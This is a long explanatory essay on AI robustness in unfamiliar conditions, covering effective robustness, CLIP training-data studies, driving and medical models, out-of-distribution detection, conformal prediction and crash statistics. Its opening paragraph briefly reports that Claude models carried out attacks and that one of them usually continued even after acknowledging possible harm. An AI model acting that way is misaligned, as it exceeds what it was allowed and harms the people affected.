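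The Claude incidents give this reply mixed support. Opus 4.7 went ahead with an attack significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm when the researchers gave it stronger signs that its surroundings were real, but usually continued anyway. A hospital that tells an agent not to change prescriptions should therefore also withhold permission to change them.

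## Do broadly trained models fail less in unfamiliar conditions?

Supporters of foundation models expect broad training to help most in unfamiliar conditions. To test this, researchers have to measure whether a broadly trained model loses less accuracy than other models when conditions change. Higher accuracy everywhere would not show that breadth helps with unfamiliar conditions in particular.

### Effective robustness

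Suppose model A is right on 80% of ordinary test images and 75% of images from new conditions, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly more accurate in the new conditions, but it loses 14 points there and A loses only 5. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use this example to introduce a measure called effective robustness. They first plot the results of many standard models and fit a line, β, that predicts a model's accuracy in new conditions from its ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is the accuracy a model achieves beyond that prediction:

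ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is ordinary accuracy and acc₂ is accuracy in the new conditions. If standard models that score 80% on the ordinary test typically score 68% in the new conditions, A's effective robustness is 75 − 68 = 7 points. If those that score 90% on the ordinary test typically score 80% in the new conditions, B's is 76 − 80 = −4 points.

An engineer who cared only about accuracy in the new conditions would still choose B. Effective robustness helps researchers find out what makes models robust, but it does not measure how safe they are.

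Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Most techniques for making models robust gave no benefit on real photographs from new sources. Only training on more varied data helped with several kinds of change, and the gains were small. Among the more accurate models, some of the best scored only one or two percentage points higher on the new photographs than expected from their accuracy on the standard test, and one trained on 300 million images scored slightly lower than expected.

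### Where CLIP's robustness came from

In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, did much better than most earlier models. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that on a newer collection of photographs like those in ImageNet, most earlier models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy and CLIP lost about 6. A CLIP model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet would therefore score about 69% on the newer photographs, compared with the 63% expected from earlier models. This difference of 6 points is its effective robustness.

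Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness, including the size of the training set, the variety of its images and the use of language. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one network on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. The text made the network no more robust. They also converted the captions of a large web collection into class labels by simple word matching. A network trained on these labels, without a language model, performed about as well as one trained by CLIP's method. They concluded that the variety of CLIP's images explained nearly all of its robustness. Captions helped indirectly, because they let developers use images that nobody had labelled.

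Varied training data could help in two ways. A model might learn features that work even in conditions absent from that data, or the data might include examples of the test conditions. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using a test set of black-and-white sketches. They started with about 200 million training images and removed the 8.3 million that resembled a test sketch more closely than ImageNet's own training images did.

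After retraining, CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. Standard models with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so the retrained model's effective robustness was still about 31 points. The team concluded that close matches were not the main reason for CLIP's success. But the training set still contained millions of other drawings, so a model could learn what a sketched dog looks like by combining photographs of dogs with sketches of cats.

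Several of the same researchers then removed the whole category of "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art, from CLIP's training data (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled 19,000 random web images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate renditions from natural photographs. They then selected 57 million images from the web collection that were almost certainly photographs, and trained CLIP from scratch on these and on other sets of the same size.

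| Training set of 57 million images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions, such as drawings, when its training data contained none. The proportion lost was similar for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so adding photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. Even the 17.8% accuracy may be an overestimate, because the classifier that selected the photographs was right about 98% of the time, and roughly a million images that weren't photographs could have remained in the training data.

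Training on photographs helped somewhat with drawings, since models that had trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions in training to reach the same accuracy on them. But most of CLIP's apparent ability to cope with a new style came from having trained on examples of that style.

Broad training may therefore help mainly by leaving fewer cases unfamiliar. Similarly, in the cyclone experiment, networks could forecast strong storms in one ocean after training on strong storms from another, but not after training without any strong storms.

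Broader training can prevent many errors by making fewer cases unfamiliar, even if the model does no better on the cases that remain unfamiliar. Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of familiar cases and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If 10% of cases are unfamiliar to a narrow model, its overall error rate is 4.9%. If broader training reduces that share to 1%, the error rate falls to about 1.4%.

The CLIP experiments are limited evidence about current systems because the retrained models were small and classified each image in a single step. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to hold for larger datasets and other kinds of model, but they did not test models that can reason at length. GPT-6 Astra's success in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that such models can work out some new situations for themselves, at least where mistakes are harmless.

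### A driving model with degraded camera images

In *Lost in Fog*, NVIDIA researchers Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested the company's driving model Alpamayo R1, which writes a reason for each path it plans. They altered the camera images from 1,996 recorded driving scenes in eight ways: darkening, brightening, light fog, dense fog and four strengths of random noise. They then measured the average distance between the planned path and the one the real car took over the next 6.4 seconds.

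The model's average error was 2.00 metres with clean images, 2.09 metres in dense fog and 2.30 metres with the heaviest noise. Predicting that the car would continue straight ahead at the same speed gave an error of 6.32 metres, so the model kept most of its advantage over this simple rule.

Individual paths changed more than these averages suggest. With the heaviest noise, 71% of them differed by more than 5 metres from the path the model had planned with clean images, on a measure that combines the changes at all 64 points along a path. If every point moves by the same distance, the combined figure is eight times that distance (√64 = 8), so 5 metres means a shift of about 0.6 metres. Priyadershi and Frtunikj say the change is enough to cross several lanes at motorway speeds, but that seems to misread their own measure. If most paths had moved by several lanes, their average error could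 not have stayed at 2.30 metres. A shift of 0.6 metres can still matter when a car is passing a cyclist.

The model's stated reason changed in 34% of the trials with altered images. When the reason changed, the path moved by 21.8 metres on the combined measure, compared with 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. These are equivalent to uniform shifts of about 2.7 and 0.5 metres. In one case, the model's plan was to keep its distance because a vehicle was directly ahead. With noise added, the plan was to keep driving because nothing needed attention, and it was stated with the same confidence.

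A changed reason could therefore be a warning that the path is unreliable. But the researchers found the changes by comparing each altered image with a clean version of the same scene, which a car driving through fog does not have. The link also does not show that the wrong reason caused the wrong path, since misreading the image could cause both.

Writing out reasons improved the model's planning. When the researchers prevented it from doing so, its average error across all conditions rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. But there was little sign that reasoning gave extra protection against bad conditions, because it helped about as much with clean images as with altered ones. At the heaviest noise, the model's error was 0.22 metres higher than on clean images, both with and without written reasons.

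The error grew most in scenes where the car had to stop for a signal or follow another vehicle. Priyadershi and Frtunikj say that the model is most fragile where it performs best, citing its low error when following a vehicle. The figures in their follow-up paper, *When and How Severely* (2026), do not support this. With clean images, the average error was 1.75 metres for following a vehicle, 1.54 for passing and 1.31 for keeping in lane.

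The study cannot show whether broad training made Alpamayo more robust, because it included no narrow learned model for comparison. Alpamayo may also have trained on real fog and darkness, which would make those conditions familiar. The researchers generated the fog and noise by computer, and Taori and colleagues found that a classifier's robustness to artificial changes is at best a weak guide to its robustness in real new conditions.

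### General and specialised models in medicine

Several medical studies compare general models with specialised ones. One of the hardest tests is RadLE 2.0, in which researchers at Ashoka University in India gave 200 difficult radiology cases to 16 AI models and a panel of radiologists. Correct answers earned more points if the model or doctor was confident, and confident mistakes lost points. The radiologists scored 989 out of 2,000 and the best model, Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

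On RadLE 2.0, Google's Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists in accuracy alone. This was rapid progress, since on the first version of the test, in September 2025, the best model was right about 30% of the time and radiologists 83%. Models trained specifically for medicine did worse than the leading general models. They answered almost every case and were often wrong.

General models also tended to do better than specialised medical models on a test that required them to search complete scans for evidence. In *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.73 out of 1 on brain tumours, which are fairly easy to see. On small lung tumours, no model scored above 0.14 when it also had to give the right location.

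*DALPHIN* (2026) compared PathChat, an AI assistant built for pathology (the study of tissue under a microscope), with general models from OpenAI and Google. PathChat made better diagnoses than both and came close to expert pathologists, who were slightly better on harder diagnoses and rare cancers. The general models did worse than non-expert pathologists even on basic diagnoses and common cancers. This may be because the internet has far fewer captioned microscope slides than ordinary medical scans.

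General models seem to struggle more with reading medical images than with using medical software. *ABRA* (2026) tested AI agents on radiology tasks that required operating an image viewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed every annotation task when it was given the correct findings, but only 2% when it had to find the abnormalities itself. The best of the ten models completed 25% without being given the findings.

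A case that is hard for a doctor may be familiar to a model. A doctor may see a rare disease once in a career, while a model may have trained on hundreds of published images of it. In *DDX-TRACE* (2026), models did not do markedly worse on cases that doctors had rated as rarer or more difficult. The study attributes their mistakes mainly to poor planning and failure to gather the right evidence, problems that also affected ordinary cases.

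In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (October 2026) tested seven leading AI systems on 32 real patients, each with a feature known to mislead systems that rely on familiar patterns. They found that the models stopped reading an image after the first abnormality, which could be dangerous if an obvious fracture led them to miss a small tumour. Because the researchers chose the cases for their difficulty, the test cannot show how often such mistakes would occur in an ordinary clinic.

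The specialised models in these comparisons are usually foundation models adapted to medicine, so the results provide little evidence about narrow classifiers such as the software in the Swedish mammography trial. They do suggest that a model's breadth matters less than whether it has trained on enough relevant images. GMJ News' *Generalist AI Models Trained on Routine Hospital Imaging Improve Neurological Diagnosis* (2026) similarly reports that a model trained on a health system's routine brain scans performed well on several tasks, and that those scans were better for training than carefully selected research collections. Such a model is broad within one field, and its training data come from the setting where doctors would use it.

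### Average ability and consistency

Even a model that copes well with new conditions on average may be too unpredictable for safety-critical work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure several aspects of reliability separately from accuracy. One is outcome consistency, which depends on whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task:

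C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)², summed over all T tasks

Here pₜ is the share of attempts at task t that succeed. A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of their attempts at ten tasks. The first always completes nine tasks and always fails the tenth, so its consistency is 1. The second has a 90% chance of success on every task, which gives a consistency of (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. Engineers can find the first agent's weak task and forbid it, but they can't do that with the second because it may fail at any task.

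A majority vote over several attempts can help the second agent if its errors are independent, but it can't help the first, which makes the same mistake every time. Voting also works only if the agent can compare answers before it acts, because some actions, such as giving a drug, can't be undone.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability. They identify consistency and the ability to predict failures as the areas that need the most work.

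This helps explain how a model can solve problems that mathematicians could not and still be unfit for a safety function. In mathematics, a model can make many attempts, and a computer can check each proof. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is over 99%. A model controlling a car or a ventilator has to be right every time. If each decision has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance of making 1,000 independent decisions without a mistake is about 37%.

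Safety standards require error rates far below 1%. In the main international standard for electronic safety systems, the strictest level for a rarely needed function is between one dangerous failure in 10,000 uses and one in 100,000. A model that succeeds 99% of the time fails at least 100 times too often to do such a job without independent safeguards.

The severity of failures matters too. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violation, and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks, with a severity of 0.25, scores 0.99, and so does an agent that causes the worst possible harm in 1% of tasks. A hospital would have good reason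 to prefer the first agent. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also report frequency and severity separately, and leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere cannot hide a rare disaster.

High scores on ability tests also do not guarantee good results in ordinary work. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index of AI capabilities.

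### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would test narrow and general models on the same task, in a condition that researchers had removed from both sets of training data. Following Mayilvahanan and colleagues' method, researchers could, for example, remove every snowy scene from a collection of driving data and train four kinds of pedestrian detector on the rest.

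| Detector | Snow in its driving data | Snow in its pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | none | no pretraining |
| General, without snow | none | none |
| General, with text about snow | none | written descriptions only |
| General, with snow | none | images and descriptions |

The researchers would train narrow detectors of several sizes to establish how accuracy in snow normally depends on ordinary accuracy. They could then calculate each general detector's effective robustness, which is how far its accuracy in snow exceeds the level predicted by its ordinary accuracy. If the general detector trained without snow were well above that level, broad training would have taught it to handle something new. If only the detector trained with snow images were above it, breadth would have helped by supplying examples. A good result for the detector trained with written descriptions of snow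 would support the claim that a car can learn about a hazard from text before seeing it.

The researchers would also need to remove an equal number of random images, as the cyclone study did, to check that the smaller amount of data did not cause the results. They should train each detector several times, because models with equal scores on the ordinary test can behave differently elsewhere. For safety, they should count missed pedestrians separately from false alarms.

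The main obstacle is the general model's pretraining. Researchers would have to find and remove nearly every image and description of snow from a vast dataset, then retrain the model from scratch. Even then, the result might not apply to smoke, floods or an unfamiliar vehicle.

A cheaper test would use objects that did not exist when either model's developers collected their data. For example, if a city introduces a new kind of delivery robot, researchers could film it on the street and test both models on the recordings before either is trained on images of it.

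## Can a system recognise its limits in time for a safe fallback?

A robotaxi that has never seen a delivery robot can still act safely around one without identifying it, if the car detects that the object is unfamiliar and has a safe fallback. The same is true of any narrow system approved for limited conditions, because those limits protect people only if something detects when the system has gone beyond them. Methods that flag inputs unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution detection.

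### Why a classifier can be sure of a wrong answer

The obvious warning sign is low confidence, but a classifier can be highly confident about something it has never seen. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a model that has learned to tell cats from dogs and then receives a picture of an aeroplane. Suppose the model relies on a single feature, u, which measures how pointed the outlines are, because cats have more pointed ears than most dogs. Its score for "cat" is 3u and its score for "dog" is −3u. A typical cat has a u of 1, so the probability of "cat" is

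e³ / (e³ + e⁻³) ≈ 0.998

An aeroplane with sharp wings and a sharp tail might have a u of 2. The scores are then 6 and −6, and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.999994, which is higher than it gave for the real cat.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of −8 and −14 would give the same 0.998, even if a score of −8 meant that almost nothing in the picture resembled a cat. Scores can also keep growing as inputs become stranger. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that a common type of network is almost always highly confident about such inputs. These networks are built from linear pieces, so the gap between two scores generally widens in proportion to the distance from the training data. The paper's new training method greatly reduced this confidence without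 harming accuracy on ordinary inputs. However, it dealt with inputs far from the training data, and many dangerous new inputs closely resemble that data.

Better calibration does not solve the problem either. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Engineers can often improve calibration by dividing every score by a constant chosen using labelled examples. Dividing by 3 lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.88 for the cat and 0.98 for the aeroplane. The probability is still higher for the aeroplane, so no threshold could reject it and accept the cat.

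### Confidence, distance and disagreement

Despite this weakness, a confidence threshold is the simplest detector and often a competitive one. Engineers run the model on familiar examples, record its highest probability for each, and choose a cut-off that most of them pass. The system flags anything below the cut-off. Li and colleagues tested this approach and close variants on 14 image models. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. They also had difficulty with familiar photographs that show several known objects, because the model is uncertain which label to choose.

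Another method uses the features the network computes just before its final scores. Engineers average these features for each class and measure how far a new input's features are from the nearest average. The usual measure, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much each feature normally varies. A difference of 2 counts as 2 for a feature that typically varies by 1, but as 0.5 for one that typically varies by 4.

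Distance-based detection fails when training has not required the network to learn the relevant feature. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used distance to pick out dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network had never had to separate dogs from cats. A detector can also react to irrelevant features. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot whose training images all came from buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling may trigger an alarm even though its colour does not affect whether the robot will hit something.

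Engineers can also train several networks from different random starting points and flag inputs on which their predictions differ. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, but the disagreement shows that the networks have learned different rules. If both give 0.5, the average is the same, but both predictions indicate an ambiguous picture. One common measure of disagreement takes the entropy (uncertainty) of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions. The result is about 0.53 bits in the first case and zero in the second.

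With more training data, the networks' outputs become more similar, even for inputs unlike any in that data. In an experiment by Li and colleagues with a related method, detection of unfamiliar inputs therefore got worse as the amount of familiar data increased. Hodge and colleagues consider such methods useful for testing a model before release, but inadequate for most safety-critical monitoring during operation.

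Adding an "other" class helps only if its examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the system will receive. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in the "other" class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single answer, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one:

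P(y is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

Here C(x) is the set of labels for input x, y is the correct label, and α is the error rate engineers will accept. In a simple version with α at 10%, they take 99 labelled examples not used in training. For each, they calculate 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct label, then sort the results and take the 90th smallest. If that value is 0.8, the set for a new input includes every label with a probability of at least 0.2. An object with probabilities of 0.67 for "vehicle", 0.24 for "bicycle" and 0.09 for "pedestrian" gets the set {vehicle, bicycle}.

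The guarantee holds because the new case is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of 100 cases, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This requires exchangeability, meaning that the new case could have swapped places with any of the 99 examples without changing the probabilities. A poor model does not break the guarantee, but it makes the sets larger. Exchangeability fails when conditions change. If the object is a horse and "horse" is not on the list, no set can contain the right answer.

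Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained tumour detectors on tissue images from three clinics. The conformal prediction guarantee held for new images from those clinics, but not for images from two others. It also failed when the researchers changed the proportion of images with tumours. Recalibrating with 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored the guarantee, so a hospital can fix the problem if it notices the change and can get the labels.

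Even when the guarantee holds, it holds only on average over all patients. In a second test, on skin conditions, the sets contained the right label often enough overall but too rarely for melanoma. The overall rate was high enough because the sets did better on harmless moles, which are much more common. When there are only two possible labels, many sets may also be {benign, malignant}, which gives a doctor no information.

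The size of a shift in the data may not indicate how much it harms a model's predictions. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The models produced sets of possible answers that were meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. After the pandemic began, the sets did so between 12% and 100% of the time, depending on the task. Standard shift detectors flagged a shift in all eight tasks but gave almost no indication of which models would fail. Heavy reliance on a single input was a better predictor of failure, although two of the five most reliant models held up fairly well.

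### No detector works for every novelty

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether a better algorithm could overcome these failures. They call detection learnable if some algorithm approaches the performance of the best available detector as the number of familiar examples grows, whatever novelties from a specified range it later meets. They proved that this is impossible in general.

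One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar things can look the same. Suppose a detector learns only from pictures of dogs. In one place the unfamiliar animals are wolves, many of which look just like huskies, so the best detector might reject anything that looks like a husky. In another place the unfamiliar animals are cats, and the best detector accepts huskies. The training pictures are identical in both places, so no algorithm can learn from them which detector to produce.

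*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of an earlier paper, shows that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. But it also identifies practical conditions in which detection is learnable, including when images clearly differ from the training data in content and style. The researchers conclude that engineers should design different detectors for different settings rather than expect one to work everywhere.

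Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability and find that several of the negative results then become positive. Roughly, they let the number of examples needed depend on the particular problem, instead of requiring one number that is enough for all of them. This is of limited help to a safety engineer, because somebody still has to show that the examples collected are enough for the problem at hand.

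### Missed novelties and false alarms

A lower alarm threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also flags more familiar ones. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, measured this trade-off on 655 ImageNet photographs that show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images, even the best detector accepted 51% of the unfamiliar ones. The test is deliberately hard, since these photographs had already misled ImageNet's original labellers. Results also vary widely between tests. With the best detection method for each test, the image model EVA-02 accepted only 1.2% of the unfamiliar images in a set of plants, but 65% of the ImageNet photographs.

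In the next test, models that match images with text had a list of the correct names for the unfamiliar objects. The best model now accepted only 6% of these objects. When a language model instead supplied about 19,600 names of plausible lookalikes, the figure was 51%. The image features could therefore separate most of the objects, but only if someone knew in advance which objects to look for.

The pattern is similar for text. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) describes detectors that learn only from safe requests to language models and flag anything unusual. The better of the two methods had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.94, depending on the language model. A simple detector trained on labelled unsafe requests scored between 0.97 and 0.99, though it might do worse on a new kind of attack.

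Even a low rate of false alarms causes trouble when a system makes many decisions. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a car that checks ten images a second would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a rate below 0.003%.

Real novelties are so rare that nearly every alarm would be false. Suppose the car meets one every 20 hours and sees it for five seconds, or 50 images. If the detector flags half of those images and 1% of ordinary ones, it raises 25 correct alarms in 20 hours and about 7,200 false ones. Engineers can require five alarms in a row before the car reacts, but this removes fewer false alarms than it might seem, because consecutive images look alike. It also delays the car's reaction by about half a second.

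The October 2025 review by Hodge and colleagues examines detection methods from the point of view of a safety case. It warns against using a detector's accuracy to measure safety, since a 1% failure rate can still lead to serious hazards. An input's familiarity also doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. The review considers missed novelties especially important in safety-critical work, but adds that too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it. Detecting novelties that closely resemble familiar things remains an unsolved problem. Few of the studies reviewed report how long detection takes, and fewer still give the worst-case time, which engineers need to know before a car or aircraft can rely on a warning.

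### Whether general models know their limits better

Pretraining on more varied data gives a network more features for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues found that this improves detection, but slowly. Even the largest model they tested, which was trained on images from across the internet, produced indistinguishable features for some familiar and unfamiliar images.

A language model can also decline to answer a question when it lacks the knowledge. The testing firm Artificial Analysis tests this with difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those it declines. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort in November 2026, although Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second for factual accuracy. Google's Gemini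 4 Argon had a rate of 4% at high effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*.

The chance that an answer is wrong depends on these rates and also on what share of the questions the model can answer correctly. The table shows two imaginary models with the same two rates, each given 1,000 questions.

| | Knows more, guesses often | Knows less, seldom guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 300 |
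| Wrong answers | 177 | 28 |
| Declined | 123 | 672 |
| Hallucination rate | 59% | 4% |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 20% | 9% |
| Net score (right minus wrong, per 100 questions) | 52 | 27 |

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, and the first model's is better. A hospital might still prefer the second if a doctor can handle the declined questions and a wrong answer could harm a patient. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero but would be useless.

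The wide spread suggests that training choices matter, because the rate does not consistently fall as models get larger or answer more questions correctly. The tiny LFM3-1.7B had a rate of only 8%. When the test was new, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Anthropic led mainly because its models guessed less, while OpenAI and xAI did well mainly because theirs answered more questions correctly. Scoring rules could produce such differences. If training gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, guessing raises a model's expected score even when its chance of being right is only 10%. If a wrong answer loses a point, that chance must be above 50% for guessing to help.

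Declining a factual question is also easier than noticing danger in a scene that looks ordinary. A lorry carrying traffic lights contains only familiar objects, but a car may mistake the lights for working signals. A vision-language model might interpret the scene correctly, and researchers have started to use such models as monitors. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Rohan Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a monitor for robots. A fast check compares the current scene with the robot's past experience. If the scene looks unusual, a slower language model chooses a fallback, while the robot keeps to movements that leave every fallback possible. The fast check detected anomalies better than GPT models that reasoned through each scene.

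FORTRESS, a later system that Hodge and colleagues also describe, uses foundation models to identify safe places to go and kinds of failure to avoid, then plans a route. Its developers reported in 2025 that it distinguished safe from unsafe situations more accurately than a slow reasoning model did, and made a drone's flights safer. Both projects tested only anomalies that the researchers had thought of. Hodge and colleagues add that a foundation model's pretraining data may have included the "novel" test objects, and that fine-tuning the model can make it worse at detecting novelty.

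### When stopping is dangerous

A detector is useful only if the system has a safe response. On a quiet street, a car can usually slow down and stop safely, but a car stopped on a motorway is a hazard. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live freeway lanes in Florida and Arizona in October 2025. Other vehicles hit both cars from behind, and both drivers died. Tesla's reports confirm that a driver-assistance system was engaged, but the company redacted its accounts of what happened. The crashes show the danger of stopping in a live lane, but it is unclear whether the software initiated the stops.

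The alarm threshold should be higher where stopping is dangerous. Under the braking rule, the car needs a higher probability of a hazard before it stops if a needless stop would do more harm relative to a missed hazard. Moving out of the way can also be dangerous, as it was when the Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback has to keep it flying. One approach is to pair a learned controller with a simpler one that engineers can verify. A monitor repeatedly calculates every state the aircraft could reach in the next few moments. If any of them is unsafe, the simpler controller takes over while the aircraft can still recover. This method needs accurate sensors and a correct model of how the aircraft moves, but it does not have to recognise what is unusual about the situation.

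Handing control to a pilot is not always safe. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447. The autopilot, which was conventional software, correctly detected its limit and disconnected, but the crew were unprepared for what followed. French investigators found that the crew never recognised that the aircraft had stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

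### How quickly people take over

Drivers have much less time than that. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control at 70 mph when nothing dangerous was happening. They took about 2 to 26 seconds, and generally longer if they had been reading. People react faster in an emergency, but a driver who grabs the wheel quickly may not understand the situation.

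The delay before braking determines how far ahead a car must detect a problem. Suppose its detector takes half a second and the car then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the software does the braking, the car needs about 100 metres to stop from 70 mph. If it waits for the driver to brake, it needs about 160 metres when the driver takes 2 seconds to respond, and about 900 metres when the driver takes 26 seconds. A car can give that much warning before the end of a mapped motorway, but not before an unfamiliar object in the road. UN rules for automated lane keeping normally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts an emergency stop, so the car must drive safely until then.

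Drivers may also trust the automation too much to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable but imperfect car on a test track. The researchers explained the car's limits, and some drivers also received reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel. After about half an hour, the car headed towards a stationary vehicle or a large bag. Twenty-one people (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object, apparently because they expected the car to respond. The Tempe operator was looking at a phone, but this experiment suggests that making drivers watch the road would not prevent every such crash.

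### Remote assistance

Robotaxis have no driver on board, so they request help from remote workers. Typically, the car stops or slows down and sends images and a question, such as whether it may go around a parked lorry. The worker answers or suggests a route, and the car still does the driving. This avoids steering over a mobile connection, which can lag or fail. But the worker cannot help if the car does not detect the problem, and the answer may come too late if the danger is seconds away.

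Cruise said in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time and that it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. This ratio works if cars need help at different times. If each of 1,000 cars needs help 3% of the time, about 30 will need it at any moment, and 50 assistants, one for every 20 cars, will nearly always be enough. If something confuses all 1,000 cars at once and each request takes a minute, the last car waits 20 minutes. Waymo had this kind of problem during the San Francisco power cut.

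## What can testing and the driverless-car record prove?

Detectors and fallbacks can both fail, so a company also needs evidence of how often its whole system causes harm. The most direct way to get it is to drive the cars and count the crashes. The count proves less when failures are rare, or when the cars or the roads change.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small chance, λ, of a failure in every mile, and that the miles are independent. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is

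(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

If the failure rate λ is 3/n per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is e⁻³, or about 5%. At higher failure rates, it is even smaller. After n miles without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For example, 3 million miles without a failure support a claim of less than one failure per million miles. The true rate may be far lower, but engineers can't establish that from the record alone.

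Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this kind of calculation to self-driving cars in 2016. Human drivers set a demanding standard because deaths are rare per mile. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher than the lower figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Each death during the test would increase the number of miles required.

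| Deaths during the test | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.1 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 270 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 430 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 570 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 700 million |

Measuring the death rate takes much more driving than putting a limit on it. Estimating the rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence, requires about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.7 billion miles.

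Testing alone can't show that an airliner's critical systems are reliable enough. Showing a rate below one failure per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that nobody can measure the reliability of life-critical software this way. They also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, and proving that would take just as much testing.

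### New software and new cities

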